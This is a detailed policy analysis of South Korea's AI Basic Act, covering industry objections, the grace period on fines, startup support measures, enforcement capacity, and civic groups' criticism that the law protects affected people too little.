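CCIA and ITIF published their objections in autumn 2025, while the Decree was still a draft. CCIA wanted deployers alone to bear the notice and labelling duties, because a foreign developer often cannot see how a customer presents its model to the public. This demand would shift more routine work onto startups than any of the others. A small company that generates images with a large model through a paid interface would have to mark them itself, although the model's supplier could often embed an invisible mark more easily. A pending bill, described by 안, would divide the labelling duty between the supplier and the company using the model.

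Other parts of CCIA's list would help small firms. It asked that one clear label or notice satisfy the separate requirements of Article 31. It also objected that the ministry could take 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to confirm whether a product is high-impact AI. CCIA proposed a fast track of perhaps 15 days for products that are clearly unlikely to be in that category. Under its proposal, a firm that reasonably judged its product to be outside the category could launch while it waited, and would not be liable for missing safety measures if the ministry later disagreed. A startup with a few months' cash left would value that protection more than Google would. The proposal's weakness is that someone would have to decide afterwards whether the firm's judgment was reasonable.

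ITIF went further and questioned the duties themselves. It wants the Assembly to replace mandatory labels with voluntary standards for recording where content came from, and to judge high-impact AI by measurable results instead of paperwork. Each ministry would set targets for AI in its own field, and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science would design the tests. Startups might prefer taking a test to writing plans, but they wouldn't know what their products had to achieve until the ministries set the targets, so the uncertainty they complain about could get worse.

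ITIF and the startups directly disagree about public support. Article 17 directs the government to give small and medium-sized firms priority when it supports the AI industry. ITIF wants to remove that priority, arguing that South Korea needs large companies to compete globally and that support should not depend on company size.

### Whether the Act favours Korean or foreign firms

One domestic complaint is that the Act binds Korean firms of every size, while only large foreign firms must appoint a representative. Both points are true, but the representative required by Article 36 is an extra duty that no Korean firm has. The Act explicitly covers foreign firms, as Eichen notes, so a three-person company in Berlin that sells an image generator to Koreans must give them the same notice and labels as a three-person company in Seoul.

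The Act therefore does not exempt small foreign firms from the main duties, but enforcement may still favour them. The ministry can visit the Seoul company, order it to correct a fault and fine it if it refuses. The Berlin company has nobody in South Korea for the ministry to deal with, and a fine of at most $20,000 may not be worth collecting from abroad. The complaint is plausible as a prediction about enforcement, though the grace period has left little enforcement to compare.

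ITIF argues the reverse, that Article 36 discriminates against foreign companies by using revenue and user numbers to trigger stricter oversight. It wants oversight to depend only on whether a system is high-impact, wherever the provider is based. Article 36 does single out foreign firms, and a breach can lead to an immediate fine. But it exempts foreign companies with an office in Seoul, which, like Korean companies, already have an address where the ministry can reach them. The thresholds determine which other foreign companies must appoint a local contact, and they do not add a second set of safety rules.

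More firms could be affected. The ministry named only Google and OpenAI in January 2026, but the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, advises American AI, platform, cloud and business software companies that serve Korean users from abroad to review the requirement.

CCIA also says the computing threshold for high-performance AI, set at 10^26 operations, is discriminatory because it would fall disproportionately on American companies while sparing Korean and Chinese rivals. It cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used less computing than models above the threshold but that CCIA considers comparable to them. CCIA warns that the threshold may conflict with South Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under its free trade agreement with the United States.

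The threshold applies equally to models from every country, so CCIA's trade argument rests on the threshold's effects. A neutral rule can breach trade commitments in this way, but CCIA only raises the possibility and does not work through the legal tests. It also concedes that the safety requirements are not strict and match what the industry already does voluntarily. The ministry said in January 2026 that no system yet met the threshold, so the unequal burden was hypothetical at that point. CCIA makes a stronger technical objection that the threshold will miss capable models from any country as developers learn to do more with less computing.

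### How long to wait before enforcing the Act

The Korea Internet Corporations Association asked for a longer delay than the other groups. At a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, its chairman, Park Seong-ho, proposed starting the Act's support measures first and phasing in the regulatory parts after a grace period of two to three years. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, he argued that the whole industry could face a heavy burden if Korea enforced the rules before anyone else.

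The chairman also repeated the association's objection to investigations based on a complaint alone. Critics feared that competitors could trigger them with false reports. The ministry partly met this objection in its September 2025 plans, which allowed it to skip an investigation if a complaint was unjust or it already had enough evidence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

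CCIA asked for a shorter delay in enforcement, of at least six months and preferably a year, and ITIF asked for a period of warnings before fines. The government's grace period of at least one year broadly met both requests. It fell well short of the internet association's request because it did not postpone the duties themselves. The Decree was also issued at the last minute, which confirmed the association's December 2025 warning about late rules.

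Trade groups still disagree about timing. The FKI wants the ministry to finish its outstanding notices quickly, so that companies know what to prepare. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents global software companies that sell AI and tools for building it, wants one of them delayed. In August 2026 it asked the ministry to delay the notice on high-performance AI until work on revising the Act was complete (BSA, 2026). A delay suits companies that expect the revision to remove a duty, but it leaves other companies without instructions.

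Amazon Web Services, the American cloud company, has been more complimentary. At a conference in Seoul on 6 October 2026, its head of AI policy for Asia-Pacific, Frederico Costa, praised South Korea for spending the first year on guidance more than enforcement. He said this was the right order because it gave companies and the government time to make the duties workable, and that he often cites South Korea to other countries drafting AI rules (김 (2026), in *"같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야"…AWS가 짚은 규제 장벽*).

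His praise suggests that not all big technology companies oppose the Act. However, he was praising the government's restraint, which gives little indication of how the duties will work once fines begin. Amazon also belongs to CCIA, which had asked for such a delay.

Costa complained that rules differ between countries, so a company has to rebuild the same service slightly differently for each market. He said the largest cost rarely comes from any single country's rules. He cited a survey by the consultancy Strand Partners in which European firms spent about 40% of their technology budgets on compliance, and firms unsure of their obligations planned to invest about 20% less in AI. Both figures are European, and the second shows a correlation, so they cannot measure what the Korean law costs.

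Costa proposes that countries rely on common standards, such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Korean startup that sells abroad could then reuse much of its compliance work. One that sells only at home would gain less, and might have to pay for a certificate that the Act does not currently require.

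## The government's answer: suspended fines, a help desk and a call to support startups

The government turned down requests to postpone the duties and brought the Act into force on schedule. But it held back most enforcement and offered startups free advice and support programmes.

### The case for starting on time

Officials have defended the Act partly by arguing that companies need predictable rules. In November 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, said he wanted ministries to build their own AI laws around the Act, so that companies could predict the rules and the public could feel safe (the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화* (2026)). Predictability is also a reason to legislate early, since designing a product to meet a legal requirement costs less than changing it later.

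Startups objected less to that reasoning than to how late the details came. A Financial News editorial, *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), expressed a similar view four days before the Act took effect. It welcomed a legal framework at a time of industrial instability, but urged the government in its headline to prevent confusion for businesses.

Lim Mun-yeong was the committee's vice chair until May 2026, according to DigitalToday's *Bae Gyeong-hun to serve as full-time deputy chair*. In a March interview with Financial News (2026), he spoke of producing Korean AI companies that the global market would recognise. He said the timing was perfect for matching companies' goals with government support, and named Rebellions, FuriosaAI and Upstage as startups already in the market. When the Act took effect, the committee also became a statutory body, which gave it more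 authority to coordinate ministries.

Delaying the whole Act might have delayed some help for the industry, but the Korea Internet Corporations Association had proposed starting the support measures on time and phasing in only the regulatory parts. The competitiveness argument therefore doesn't explain why the duties had to begin on the same day as the support.

Lee Jin-soo, the science ministry's director general for AI policy planning, told startups in January 2026 that the Act was "a promotion law" and that the ministry would not let it hinder their innovation (DigitalToday). That description is fair, since much of the Act concerns research, data and support for small firms, but it is a weaker answer to a startup that has to comply with the duties and receives none of the support.

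### What President Lee asked for

President Lee Jae-myung spoke about the Act on the day it took effect, at a meeting with his senior secretaries that dealt mostly with other reforms. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee: "Reform That Clings to Justification and Ideals"*, he called AI a key driver reshaping the economy, society and daily life. He said the state should support the industry and manage the expected side effects in advance.

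Lee also acknowledged that rules on new technology can do unintended damage. He wanted "rational and transparent policy implementation" to minimize confusion. He told his aides to listen to the industry's concerns and to help ventures and startups, which have fewer resources, adapt to the new system.

Lee's remarks were sympathetic and accepted much of the startups' account of their problem. In them he promised help in adapting to the Act, but he did not offer to change any duty, provide money or lengthen the grace period.

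### The support that followed

The government responded most directly six days later, on 28 January, when the science ministry and the Ministry of SMEs and Startups held a briefing in Seoul for more than 200 employees of AI startups. Officials explained the Act and answered common questions, a lawyer presented a strategy for responding to AI, and companies could ask for individual consultations.

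Officials also used the briefing to present support for startup growth. The AI Challenge pairs startups with larger companies and institutions, the Deep Tech Challenge Project funds large research projects, and a one-stop centre offers startups advice. Jo Gyeong-won, the startup policy chief at the SMEs ministry, promised to keep improving the system in response to feedback and to expand the support programmes.

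Lee returned to startups twice in the following week. The Korea Times' *Lee pledges to expand support for starting new biz amid AI transition* (2026) reports that on 30 January he told young founders the government would expand support for new businesses. He presented this mainly as a way to help people adapt to a job market that AI was changing. Financial News' *Lee: "Exports Hit $60 Billion"* (2026) reports that on 3 February he called for a review of all regulations on startup support "from a zero-base". Neither statement was specifically about the AI Basic Act.

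In February, the committee and the science ministry published *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), an AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 with 326 recommendations to ministries. It notes that small manufacturers struggle to obtain computing power and to bear the cost and risk of adopting AI. The SMEs ministry is to run a voucher scheme for them in 2026. The scheme helps an AI startup only indirectly, if a manufacturer with a voucher becomes its customer.

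Under the plan, state-led data centres should also be open to local companies, startups and researchers, and the science ministry should start a cloud programme for this purpose in 2026. Computing power was among the things the youngest firms in Startup Alliance's September 2025 poll wanted most, so this access may matter more to them than anything in the grace period.

In March, three ministries combined their calls for projects that bring AI into industry, worth 432 billion won, or about $286 million (Financial News' *Lee Calls 432 Billion-Won AX Integration Notice* (2026)). A single call should save small firms some searching. But the money is for adopting AI, so startups cannot treat it as a compliance budget.

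Since 21 July, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, which may also benefit startups. Under the ministry's May draft of the Decree, a product qualifies if the Korea AI·Software Industry Association confirms that it uses AI or the ministry lists it in a notice. Shin & Kim expect the association's confirmation to become a central requirement for public sales and advise suppliers to obtain it in good time.

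This preference could help a startup compete with sellers of conventional software, but not with Naver, because it covers AI products from firms of any size. Public bodies must consider AI products first, but they don't have to buy them. A startup that sells high-impact AI to public bodies also has more to prepare, because those buyers must give priority to products that have had an impact assessment.

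The July changes support demand and investment in other ways:

- National and local governments may pay some or all of the cost of AI products for people who have difficulty using them. The draft Decree's list includes people with disabilities, people aged 65 or over, job seekers and employees of small firms outside the capital region.
- A ministry may ask Korea Venture Investment, which manages the state's "fund of funds", to draw up a plan for investing in AI startups, after consulting the SMEs minister. A fund of funds puts money into private venture funds, which then choose the companies.

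Nearly all of this support helps startups find customers, capital or computing power. Very little of it would help them pay a lawyer or reduce the workload of the lone policy employee with 420 pages to read. For help with the Act, startups depend mostly on briefings, the guidelines and the support desk.

### What the grace period holds back

On 8 September 2025, the ministry reported the draft Decree to the National AI Strategy Committee and proposed a period of guidance before imposing fines. It described its approach as "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

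The government is holding off on fines and on the fact-finding investigations that Article 40 allows, but all the duties have applied since 22 January 2026. In a column published by the news site iNews24 (정 (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*), Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, stresses that the duties still apply even though the government has suspended the sanctions.

Officials have not always made this clear. At the January briefing, Lee Jin-soo told startups that the ministry would "defer regulations for at least 1 year", which a founder could easily have taken to mean that the Act did not yet require anything.

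The ministry still plans to investigate, but only in extremely exceptional circumstances that cause serious social problems, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations, DigitalToday reports. Recognising a human rights violation takes more judgement than recognising a death. A hiring system that marks down older applicants, for example, may violate their rights for years before anyone regards it as a serious social problem.

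The grace period will last at least one year, so it could end as early as 22 January 2027, but companies have no fixed date for when enforcement will begin. When the Act took effect, a ministry spokesperson said the authorities were looking at an extension if industry conditions at home and abroad warranted one, according to Ynetnews. A startup that is short of cash may put off compliance spending in the hope of an extension, and would then have little time to catch up if none came.

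### A missing label, during and after the grace period

Suppose a five-person startup runs an image generator built on another company's model. It discloses in its terms of use that the service uses generative AI. In March 2026, a faulty update removes the mark identifying the generator's pictures as AI-generated, and a competitor complains to the ministry.

The startup breaks Article 31 as soon as it supplies unmarked pictures. During the grace period, however, the ministry will normally not open an investigation, so it will not order a correction. The startup pays no fine and can ask the support desk how to fix the problem. If one of the pictures were a fake that seriously violated somebody's rights, the exception might apply and the ministry could act sooner.

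If the pictures are still unmarked after the grace period ends, the ministry can investigate the complaint, confirm the violation and order the startup to correct it. A startup that then restores the mark still pays no fine, but one that disobeys the order can be fined up to 30 million won. Ynetnews reported that failing to label generative AI could lead to a fine of this size, but did not mention the correction order that comes first.

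However, if the startup had also forgotten to tell customers in advance that it used AI, it could be fined for that breach without any order. The ministry would hold the fine back during the grace period, but could impose one afterwards if the notice were still missing.

The risk of a fine is less clear for faults that startups fixed in 2026. Once a startup has put the label back on its pictures, the ministry has nothing left to order it to correct, so a fine for the missing label is very unlikely. A fine for a past failure to give advance notice is harder to rule out, because it does not depend on an order and the duty was already in force. Punishing a startup for a fault it had fixed long before would not fit a period meant for guidance, but the startup would still depend on the ministry choosing not to fine it.

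### What companies asked the support desk

The science ministry and expert bodies run the free support desk. By late September 2026 it had received 461 online consultations, or about 13 a week since the Act took effect. According to the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026), 212 of them (46%) were about the transparency duties in Article 31, and 117 (25%) were about whether a product was high-impact AI.

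These figures contrast with the Startup Alliance survey of December 2025, in which more firms named certification, which is voluntary, than labelling as the most restrictive part of the Act. Once companies had to apply the Act, they asked most about notices and labels, which fits Shin & Kim's forecast. This suggests that the survey recorded what firms feared before they knew the rules.

The total number of consultations is harder to interpret, because one company could account for several and the figure does not separate startups from large firms. A modest number could mean that most companies have managed without help, or that many have never heard of the desk. The Electronic Times takes the questions as evidence that confusion has continued despite detailed guidelines. That seems right for the two main topics, although a working help desk would also receive a steady flow of questions.

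The help desk can explain how to judge whether a product is high-impact AI, but it will not make that decision, according to Lee Geun-woo. A firm that wants a decision must file a confirmation request with the ministry. The ministry tells firms to make their own assessment first and to apply only if they still need confirmation. The application includes a description of the product and an outline of its training data. An answer can take a long time, so Lee advises firms to allow for it in their launch schedules.

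Startups have reasons to be reluctant to submit this material. A young company's data and product design may be most of what it owns. The ministry that receives the documents also enforces the Act, and the request reveals that the company has doubts about its position. The desk's figures do not show how many founders have held back for these reasons. A company that holds back can still get free general advice, but it bears the risk of its own decision.

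### Why suspending fines leaves most of the cost

Yoo (2025) reported in *Grace period in South Korea AI law may only have limited impact* that in August 2025 the government seemed to be leaning towards suspending some or all of the Act's obligations and penalties for a few years. Businesses welcomed the idea but doubted its value, and many still worried about legal costs and wanted clearer rules and earlier guidance. The eventual relief was smaller, since the government suspended fines but not obligations and guaranteed the suspension for only one year.

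Companies still face the costs Yoo describes while fines are suspended, because the duties still apply. Lee Geun-woo says many firms overlook another burden, record-keeping. A company that concludes its product is not high-impact should record which listed fields it considered and why it thought the effect was not serious enough to qualify. Without that record, it cannot later prove that it carried out the check.

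Startup Alliance had already argued that postponing investigations would not remove the regulatory risk. After the government announced its terms, an AI industry official told DigitalToday that there was still a lot of confusion about who the rules covered. The industry expected the confusion to grow as real cases accumulated.

Suspending enforcement may prolong some of the uncertainty, because companies often learn what a vague provision means when a regulator applies it to another company. If the ministry investigates almost nobody, it will make few such decisions, and a startup in January 2027 could still have much the same guidelines as a year earlier. Guidance can partly substitute for those decisions, but only if officials publish answers that other companies can rely on.

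The grace period still helps small firms. A founder who makes an honest mistake in the first year can correct it without a penalty. Vague rules are also less dangerous while the ministry is holding back investigations, and the ministry can use the time to ask companies which rules they don't understand. Its spokesperson promised in January to keep reviewing ways to reduce the burden on industry. The grace period responds well to firms that mainly fear breaking an obscure rule, but for those that mainly lack the staff to read the rules, it only makes a delay in complying less risky.

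### The dispute over investigations

Startups feared investigations before they worried about fines, and the grace period has eased that fear only temporarily. Objections to the fact-finding clause came up on 17 December 2024, when the bill passed the Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. In response to disagreements over the bill, the science ministry said follow-up legislation was possible.

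In April 2025, the ministry met small firms and startups to discuss the Decree. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that the firms shared the internet association's worry about investigations based on a complaint alone. One startup representative said that answering a malicious complaint would take people and time away from the business, and that the process alone "could destroy a startup in an instant".

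The ministry replied that the Decree might allow exceptions. This did not satisfy the participants, who wanted the criteria written down. One objected that without written criteria, officials could interpret the word "exceptions" however they liked.

The ministry's September plans include an exception for unjust complaints, which addresses the startups' main concern if officials can recognise a malicious complaint before the startup has spent weeks responding to it. The plans also include an exception for cases where the ministry already has enough evidence, but this helps startups less because the ministry could then presumably move straight to an order.

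Startups have a strong case for quick screening of complaints, but a weak one for removing the ministry's power to investigate. The ministry often cannot tell from outside how a system works, so it would struggle to establish a violation without an investigation. Users who suspect that a loan or hiring system has treated them badly know even less. The quality of the screening will matter much more once the grace period ends, because until then the ministry will turn away nearly every complaint, fair or not.

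### Lawsuits and class actions

The ministry's suspension of fines does not prevent lawsuits. Edaily's *AI 사고, 과태료 3000만원이 문제가 아니다* (November 2026) reported a warning that companies should worry less about the 30-million-won fine than about large damages claims and class actions if high-impact AI causes harm. It linked the warning to the National Assembly's work on a class-action system. A class action can settle the claims of everyone in the same position in one lawsuit, so claims too small to pursue separately become worth bringing.

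Damages could matter more than the fine. If a faulty loan-screening system wrongly rejected 10,000 people and a court awarded each of them 100,000 won (about $66), the damages would total 1 billion won, or 33 times the maximum fine, before legal fees.

The claimants would still have to show that the company was responsible and that they had suffered a loss. A missing risk management plan would not prove either point by itself, but it would help them argue that the company had been careless. Good records would help the company argue the opposite. So a startup that ignores Article 34 because the ministry is not imposing fines may lack the records to defend itself if it is sued.

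The risk of lawsuits varies among startups. Edaily's warning concerns high-impact AI, where a mistake can deprive someone of a job, a loan or proper medical care. A startup that forgets to label a cartoon as AI-generated is unlikely to face thousands of claimants. But for lending, hiring and health products, possible lawsuits are a better reason to comply now than anything the ministry has threatened. Startups may also feel the effect through their customers, since a bank that expects to be sued will want its supplier to share the cost.

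### After 22 January 2027

In January 2026 the ministry said it was considering extending the suspension of fines, which left the end date open. Lee Geun-woo's column at the end of August still gave the length of the suspension only as at least one year. The National AI Strategy Committee met on 6 November, less than three months before the earliest date the suspension could end, but 김's account of its decisions gives no date for enforcement to begin.

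The committee did adopt a framework for future AI legislation, which responds to a different part of the startups' complaint. Even a company that understands the AI Basic Act has to watch for other ministries' rules on the same product. The government and lawmakers proposed 477 bills that mentioned AI between the start of the current Assembly in 2024 and 19 October 2026, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years.

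Ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, focus on clarifying the standards companies already face, and avoid adding duties. The committee will help ministries use the framework when they write or revise AI laws, and will check whether they follow it.

This is close to what startups have been asking for since 2025, but it came late. It is a set of principles for ministries, so companies still have to wait for clearer standards. It also has exceptions. The government will legislate quickly if AI misuse poses a real threat to people's lives, safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle, and it left room for separate laws in areas such as AI data centres.

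The committee also set up seven task forces, on subjects including training data, cyber security and a Korean supply chain for AI. None is assigned to make the Act easier to follow. The committee also cannot stop members of the Assembly from proposing new duties, as several did that summer.

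## The opposite complaint: that the law asks too little of companies

South Korean civic groups wanted an AI law passed quickly because recruiters, police and schools were already adopting AI without rules, Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, wrote in an article for APC, an international network of such groups. But they oppose the law that passed. Oh complains that lawmakers reviewed the bill in only two subcommittee meetings and that both main parties took the industry's side.

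Campaigners did win some changes, which Jang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, describes in the interview *The Rights of the "Affected person"* (2026). Lawmakers dropped a clause that would have let companies launch AI first and face regulation later. They also added impact assessments and a definition of "affected person", meaning someone on whom others use AI.

The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, made eight recommendations on the draft Enforcement Decree on 21 December 2025. More than a dozen civic, labour, consumer and lawyers' groups backed them eight days later in a joint statement, *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). The groups argued that the draft relaxed companies' responsibilities even further than the Act did and added more exceptions.

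The government did not follow at least three of the recommendations. The commission wanted operators of high-impact AI to keep records for ten years, but the final Decree requires five. It wanted a threshold of 10^25 operations for high-performance AI, but the Decree kept 10^26. It also wanted developers to have a binding duty to cooperate with deployers, but, as in the draft, they only have to "endeavour" to help.

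### Patients and job applicants are not "users"

Jang considers this the Act's biggest problem. In her example, a global company such as Microsoft builds a general AI system, the Korean telecoms company KT adapts it, and a hospital buys the result. Under the ministry's rules, the duties stop at KT. The hospital is a "user", so it has no duty to explain anything to patients, even when the system helps decide on their operation or their place in the queue. Jang also describes public institutions that, when asked why they had rejected a job applicant, replied only that another company's software had given the applicant a B.

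The commission made the same point about the draft Decree, which had no provisions to protect applicants, patients or borrowers. The Act mentions affected people in its definitions and basic principles, but the notice in Article 31 and the protection plan in Article 34 are for users. Jang's criticism is therefore right about the ministry's guidelines, but it is less certain to be right about the Act, because a court might accept Park's argument that a hospital or employer using AI it has bought is itself an operator.

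The first amendment to the Act did little to address this complaint. As Shin & Kim explain, it guarantees a say in policy to people who have difficulty using AI products. The draft rules include job seekers in this group but give them no new right to question software that rejects their applications.

Privacy law partly fills the gap. According to the law firm Hwawoo's 2024 note on automated decisions, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has since March 2024 let people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, or ask for an explanation of it. The duty to respond falls on whoever processes the personal data, which can include the hospital or employer.

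But the right covers only fully automated decisions. Jang criticises the same condition in European privacy law, because companies can avoid the rule by involving a person even slightly. The science ministry also largely excludes systems from the high-impact category if a person makes the final decision. A lender whose employee approves every AI score might therefore fall outside both laws.

The general exemption for human involvement comes from the ministry's interpretation, not from the Act itself. Lee Geun-woo, the Hwawoo lawyer, doubts that it protects a company whose staff simply copy the AI's ranking. That makes the loophole narrower than critics fear. But a rejected borrower can't see whether the employee studied the file or only clicked a button, and so would struggle to challenge the company's account.

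### Fines, and who would enforce them

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, called the rules "largely an empty shell" after the ministry released its first draft of the Decree (Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*). Min argued that the ministry had weakened the Act by delaying penalties and applying its duties to as few companies as possible.

The fines are too small to deter a large company. For one with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue. The Stimson Center wants higher penalties for this reason. The ministry's power to suspend a service is a stronger deterrent, but only if companies believe the ministry would use it.

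Min's second claim, that the draft freed most businesses that use AI from significant responsibility, is partly overstated. Min based it on the fact that a deployer need not repeat safety measures the developer has already taken. That relief covers the safety measures for high-impact AI, but deployers must still tell users about the AI, and that duty affects many more companies.

Civic groups also object that supervision is weak. According to Jie, they warn that the Act could become merely symbolic without independent oversight or meaningful penalties. The science ministry both promotes the industry and enforces the Act. Min quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

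Min expected the grace period to last several years, longer than the ministry has promised so far. Even under the shorter period, if a bank's software supplier ignored the Act in 2026, the bank's borrowers could not expect the ministry to investigate unless their case fell under its narrow exception for serious social problems. The Stimson Center recommends phasing in enforcement, with larger penalties, instead of extending the grace period.

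The human rights commission also objected that the Act had not given the ministry the power to create exceptions to fact-finding investigations by decree, and asked for the exceptions to be removed. Startups had sought them as protection against malicious complaints. The Assembly could settle the matter by writing a narrow exception into the Act.

Enforcement will still need staff after the grace period ends. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, has eight employees working on high-impact AI, and all eight have other duties (최 (2026), in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"*). The agency's plan puts the high-impact work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each employee's time, the total is equivalent to fewer than three full-time staff for the whole country. The agency's head, Kim Hyung-chul, told a parliamentary audit in October 2026 that he would consider hiring more.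 More staff would also help startups, since the agency's work includes guidance for companies.

### No banned uses

Critics are right that the Act bans no type of AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the Act's articles contains nothing on prohibited practices. The human rights commission asked that the Decree treat systems that other countries prohibit, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, as at least high-impact AI, but it didn't ask for bans. Under that proposal, an employer could still buy such a system, but the supplier would have to manage its risks.

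Oh also objects to the exemption for defence and national security. The commission warned that the draft Decree let the heads of the intelligence service, defence ministry and police decide which systems qualified, and wanted the National AI Strategy Committee to review their choices. The Act limits the exemption to AI used solely for these purposes, but this gives little protection if the agency using a system also decides whether it qualifies.

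Campaigners point most often to sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of real people. In 2024 a journalist uncovered many Telegram chatrooms where people made and shared such images of South Korean women and girls. A 2023 report by the company Security Hero found that female South Korean celebrities made up more than half of the people shown in deepfakes worldwide, according to Macao News' *Disagreements emerge over South Korea's 'world-first' AI law* (2026). Security Hero has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells identity protection. Its figure is also a share of the people depicted and does not measure how many South Koreans have been victims.

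After the AI Basic Act took effect, the human rights lawyers' association Minbyun and three other groups said it had almost no provisions to protect citizens. The Stimson Center gives the example of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a label on these images but would not stop Grok from making them. The Stimson Center adds that xAI could be fined for leaving off the label, but only if it disobeyed an order to correct this.

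Other laws deal with the images more directly. Since a 2024 amendment, making a sexual deepfake can bring up to seven years in prison, even without intent to distribute it, and viewing one is also a crime. The stronger part of the campaigners' case is that these laws punish individuals but don't address what the companies that supply the tools should have to do to prevent such images.

The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* is more favorable, describing the Act as taking meaningful steps to protect people, including requirements for explanations and human oversight of high-impact AI. These requirements may help someone seeking a loan or a job, but image generation is not among the fields the Act lists as high-impact.

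Campaigners have fewer figures for harm in hiring, lending or welfare. In an interview published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, Jang says the harms may still look fragmented. Systems in these areas operate out of public view, and a person who doesn't know that AI assessed them is unlikely to report a problem. That is a good argument for requiring notice and records, but a weaker one for banning a particular system, because a ban needs some evidence of what the system does.

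### What an injured person can do

The Act has no article on compensation. An injured person can still sue under ordinary law, but must generally prove that the company was at fault and that its system caused the harm. According to ZDNet Korea, Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told a November 2026 seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with redress. Jung wants companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and wants lawmakers to work out how existing damages law and insurance should apply.

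The case of Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, shows how long victims can wait for compensation. The startup Scatter Lab released it in December 2020, and it attracted about 750,000 users in two weeks. The company suspended it after about 20 days, amid complaints about hate speech and privacy. Scatter Lab had used messages from about 600,000 people without permission. The privacy regulator penalised the company in April 2021, but no court ordered it to compensate victims until August 2025.

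Jang recalls that when the regulator asked how many of those people were under 14, the company replied that it kept no such record. The AI Basic Act might not have changed that, because its record-keeping duty applies to high-impact AI, and a companion chatbot does not clearly fall under any of the fields the law lists.

Some lawyers want to shift the burden of proof to companies. At a forum on 30 November 2026, the lawyer Kim Ha-na discussed a family suing over a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot, and said the family would struggle to prove the company's fault under current law. According to iNews24, Kim proposed that companies should have to preserve conversations, let users see them, and prove that they were not responsible. Kim also supports class actions, but these alone would not solve the problem of proof.

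The forum concerned a separate law on protecting AI users, which the broadcasting and communications regulator announced in September. The Electronic Times reports that the regulator wants the law to include rights to refuse AI and to demand an explanation. The researchers drafting it have also suggested fines linked to revenue. Also in September, the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho and 11 colleagues introduced another bill, which would let people ask for an explanation or review of AI decisions, ZDNet Korea reports. Its sponsors say it would fill gaps in the AI Basic Act on citizens' rights and public services.

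### Would heavier duties fall on small firms first?

When the ministry opened consultation on the Decree in November 2025, civic groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry said regulation would harm competitiveness (Lee 2025, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*). According to Oh, industry and government want to promote AI companies first and add rules gradually, since adoption is still at an early stage. Startups add that each new duty would burden them most. The Stimson Center, which wants stronger penalties, accepts that the Act already places an unequal burden on small firms.

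Officials have preferred voluntary measures to address some of the public's concerns. In August 2026 the ministry presented a second draft of national AI ethics principles, which are not legally binding (최 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*). It had added accountability as a separate principle after receiving 116 written comments, and it also planned a checklist for companies. Such a checklist costs startups little to use, but people such as rejected job applicants cannot enforce it.

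At the November forum, Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at the AI company Wrtn Technologies, asked for self-regulation first and legislation only where experience showed a need. Ko said it was unrealistic to fix each element of a service's design by law. Jung, who wants better redress, also warned against adding rules just because someone expects a problem, and called for assessing the rules' social and economic effects first.

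The small-firm argument is strong against Kim Ha-na's plan, because a startup would have to store sensitive conversations and might have to pay experts to show that its chatbot had not caused a death. It is weak against revenue-linked fines, which would be smallest for the smallest companies. Duties on hospitals and employers would fall largely on startups' customers, though some of those employers would be small firms themselves. These duties might help a startup that sells hiring software, since only it and its developer carry them now.

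A company's size is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. Iruda, for example, came from a startup. Exempting small companies from the safety duties would relieve the firms least able to bear them, but their users and the people they assess would have less protection than those of a large company.

### Complaints the two sides share

The commission and industry both say the definition of high-impact AI is too vague. The commission asked for a Decree that spelled out the fields in detail and added some, while companies mostly want a narrower category. A precise list would help startups plan, even if it were longer than they would like.

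They are closer on responsibility. CCIA, the American trade group, wanted "user" to mean the person who finally receives an AI product or service, and to exclude a business that builds AI into its own service. This is similar to Jang's complaint about hospitals, though CCIA's aim was to separate developers' duties from deployers'. Its definition would benefit patients only if the rules also counted them as receiving the service.

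The positions can also be reconciled on the in-house exception. Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who raised the case of a lender using its own AI, worries that borrowers who don't know about the AI won't know to contest the result. The FKI's proposal on AI shared among affiliates, reported by the Busan Ilbo, excludes high-impact systems. The ministry could exempt an AI office assistant from the notice duties and still require the lender to tell its borrowers that it uses AI.

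Both sides also want developers to hand over more information. The FKI asked for developers to be required to give deployers their safety documents, and ten months earlier the commission had wanted cooperation to be binding. This would help a hospital answer a patient's questions. But in return the FKI would abolish the public summary, which would leave the patient worse off.

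## Can a company tell whether its product is high-impact AI?

The ministry expects companies to classify their own products with a two-step test. A product is high-impact AI only if its AI is used in one of the fields the Act lists and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Lee Geun-woo, the Hwawoo lawyer, considers this structure simple. Most of the difficulty is in the second step, though the wording of one listed field also causes doubt.

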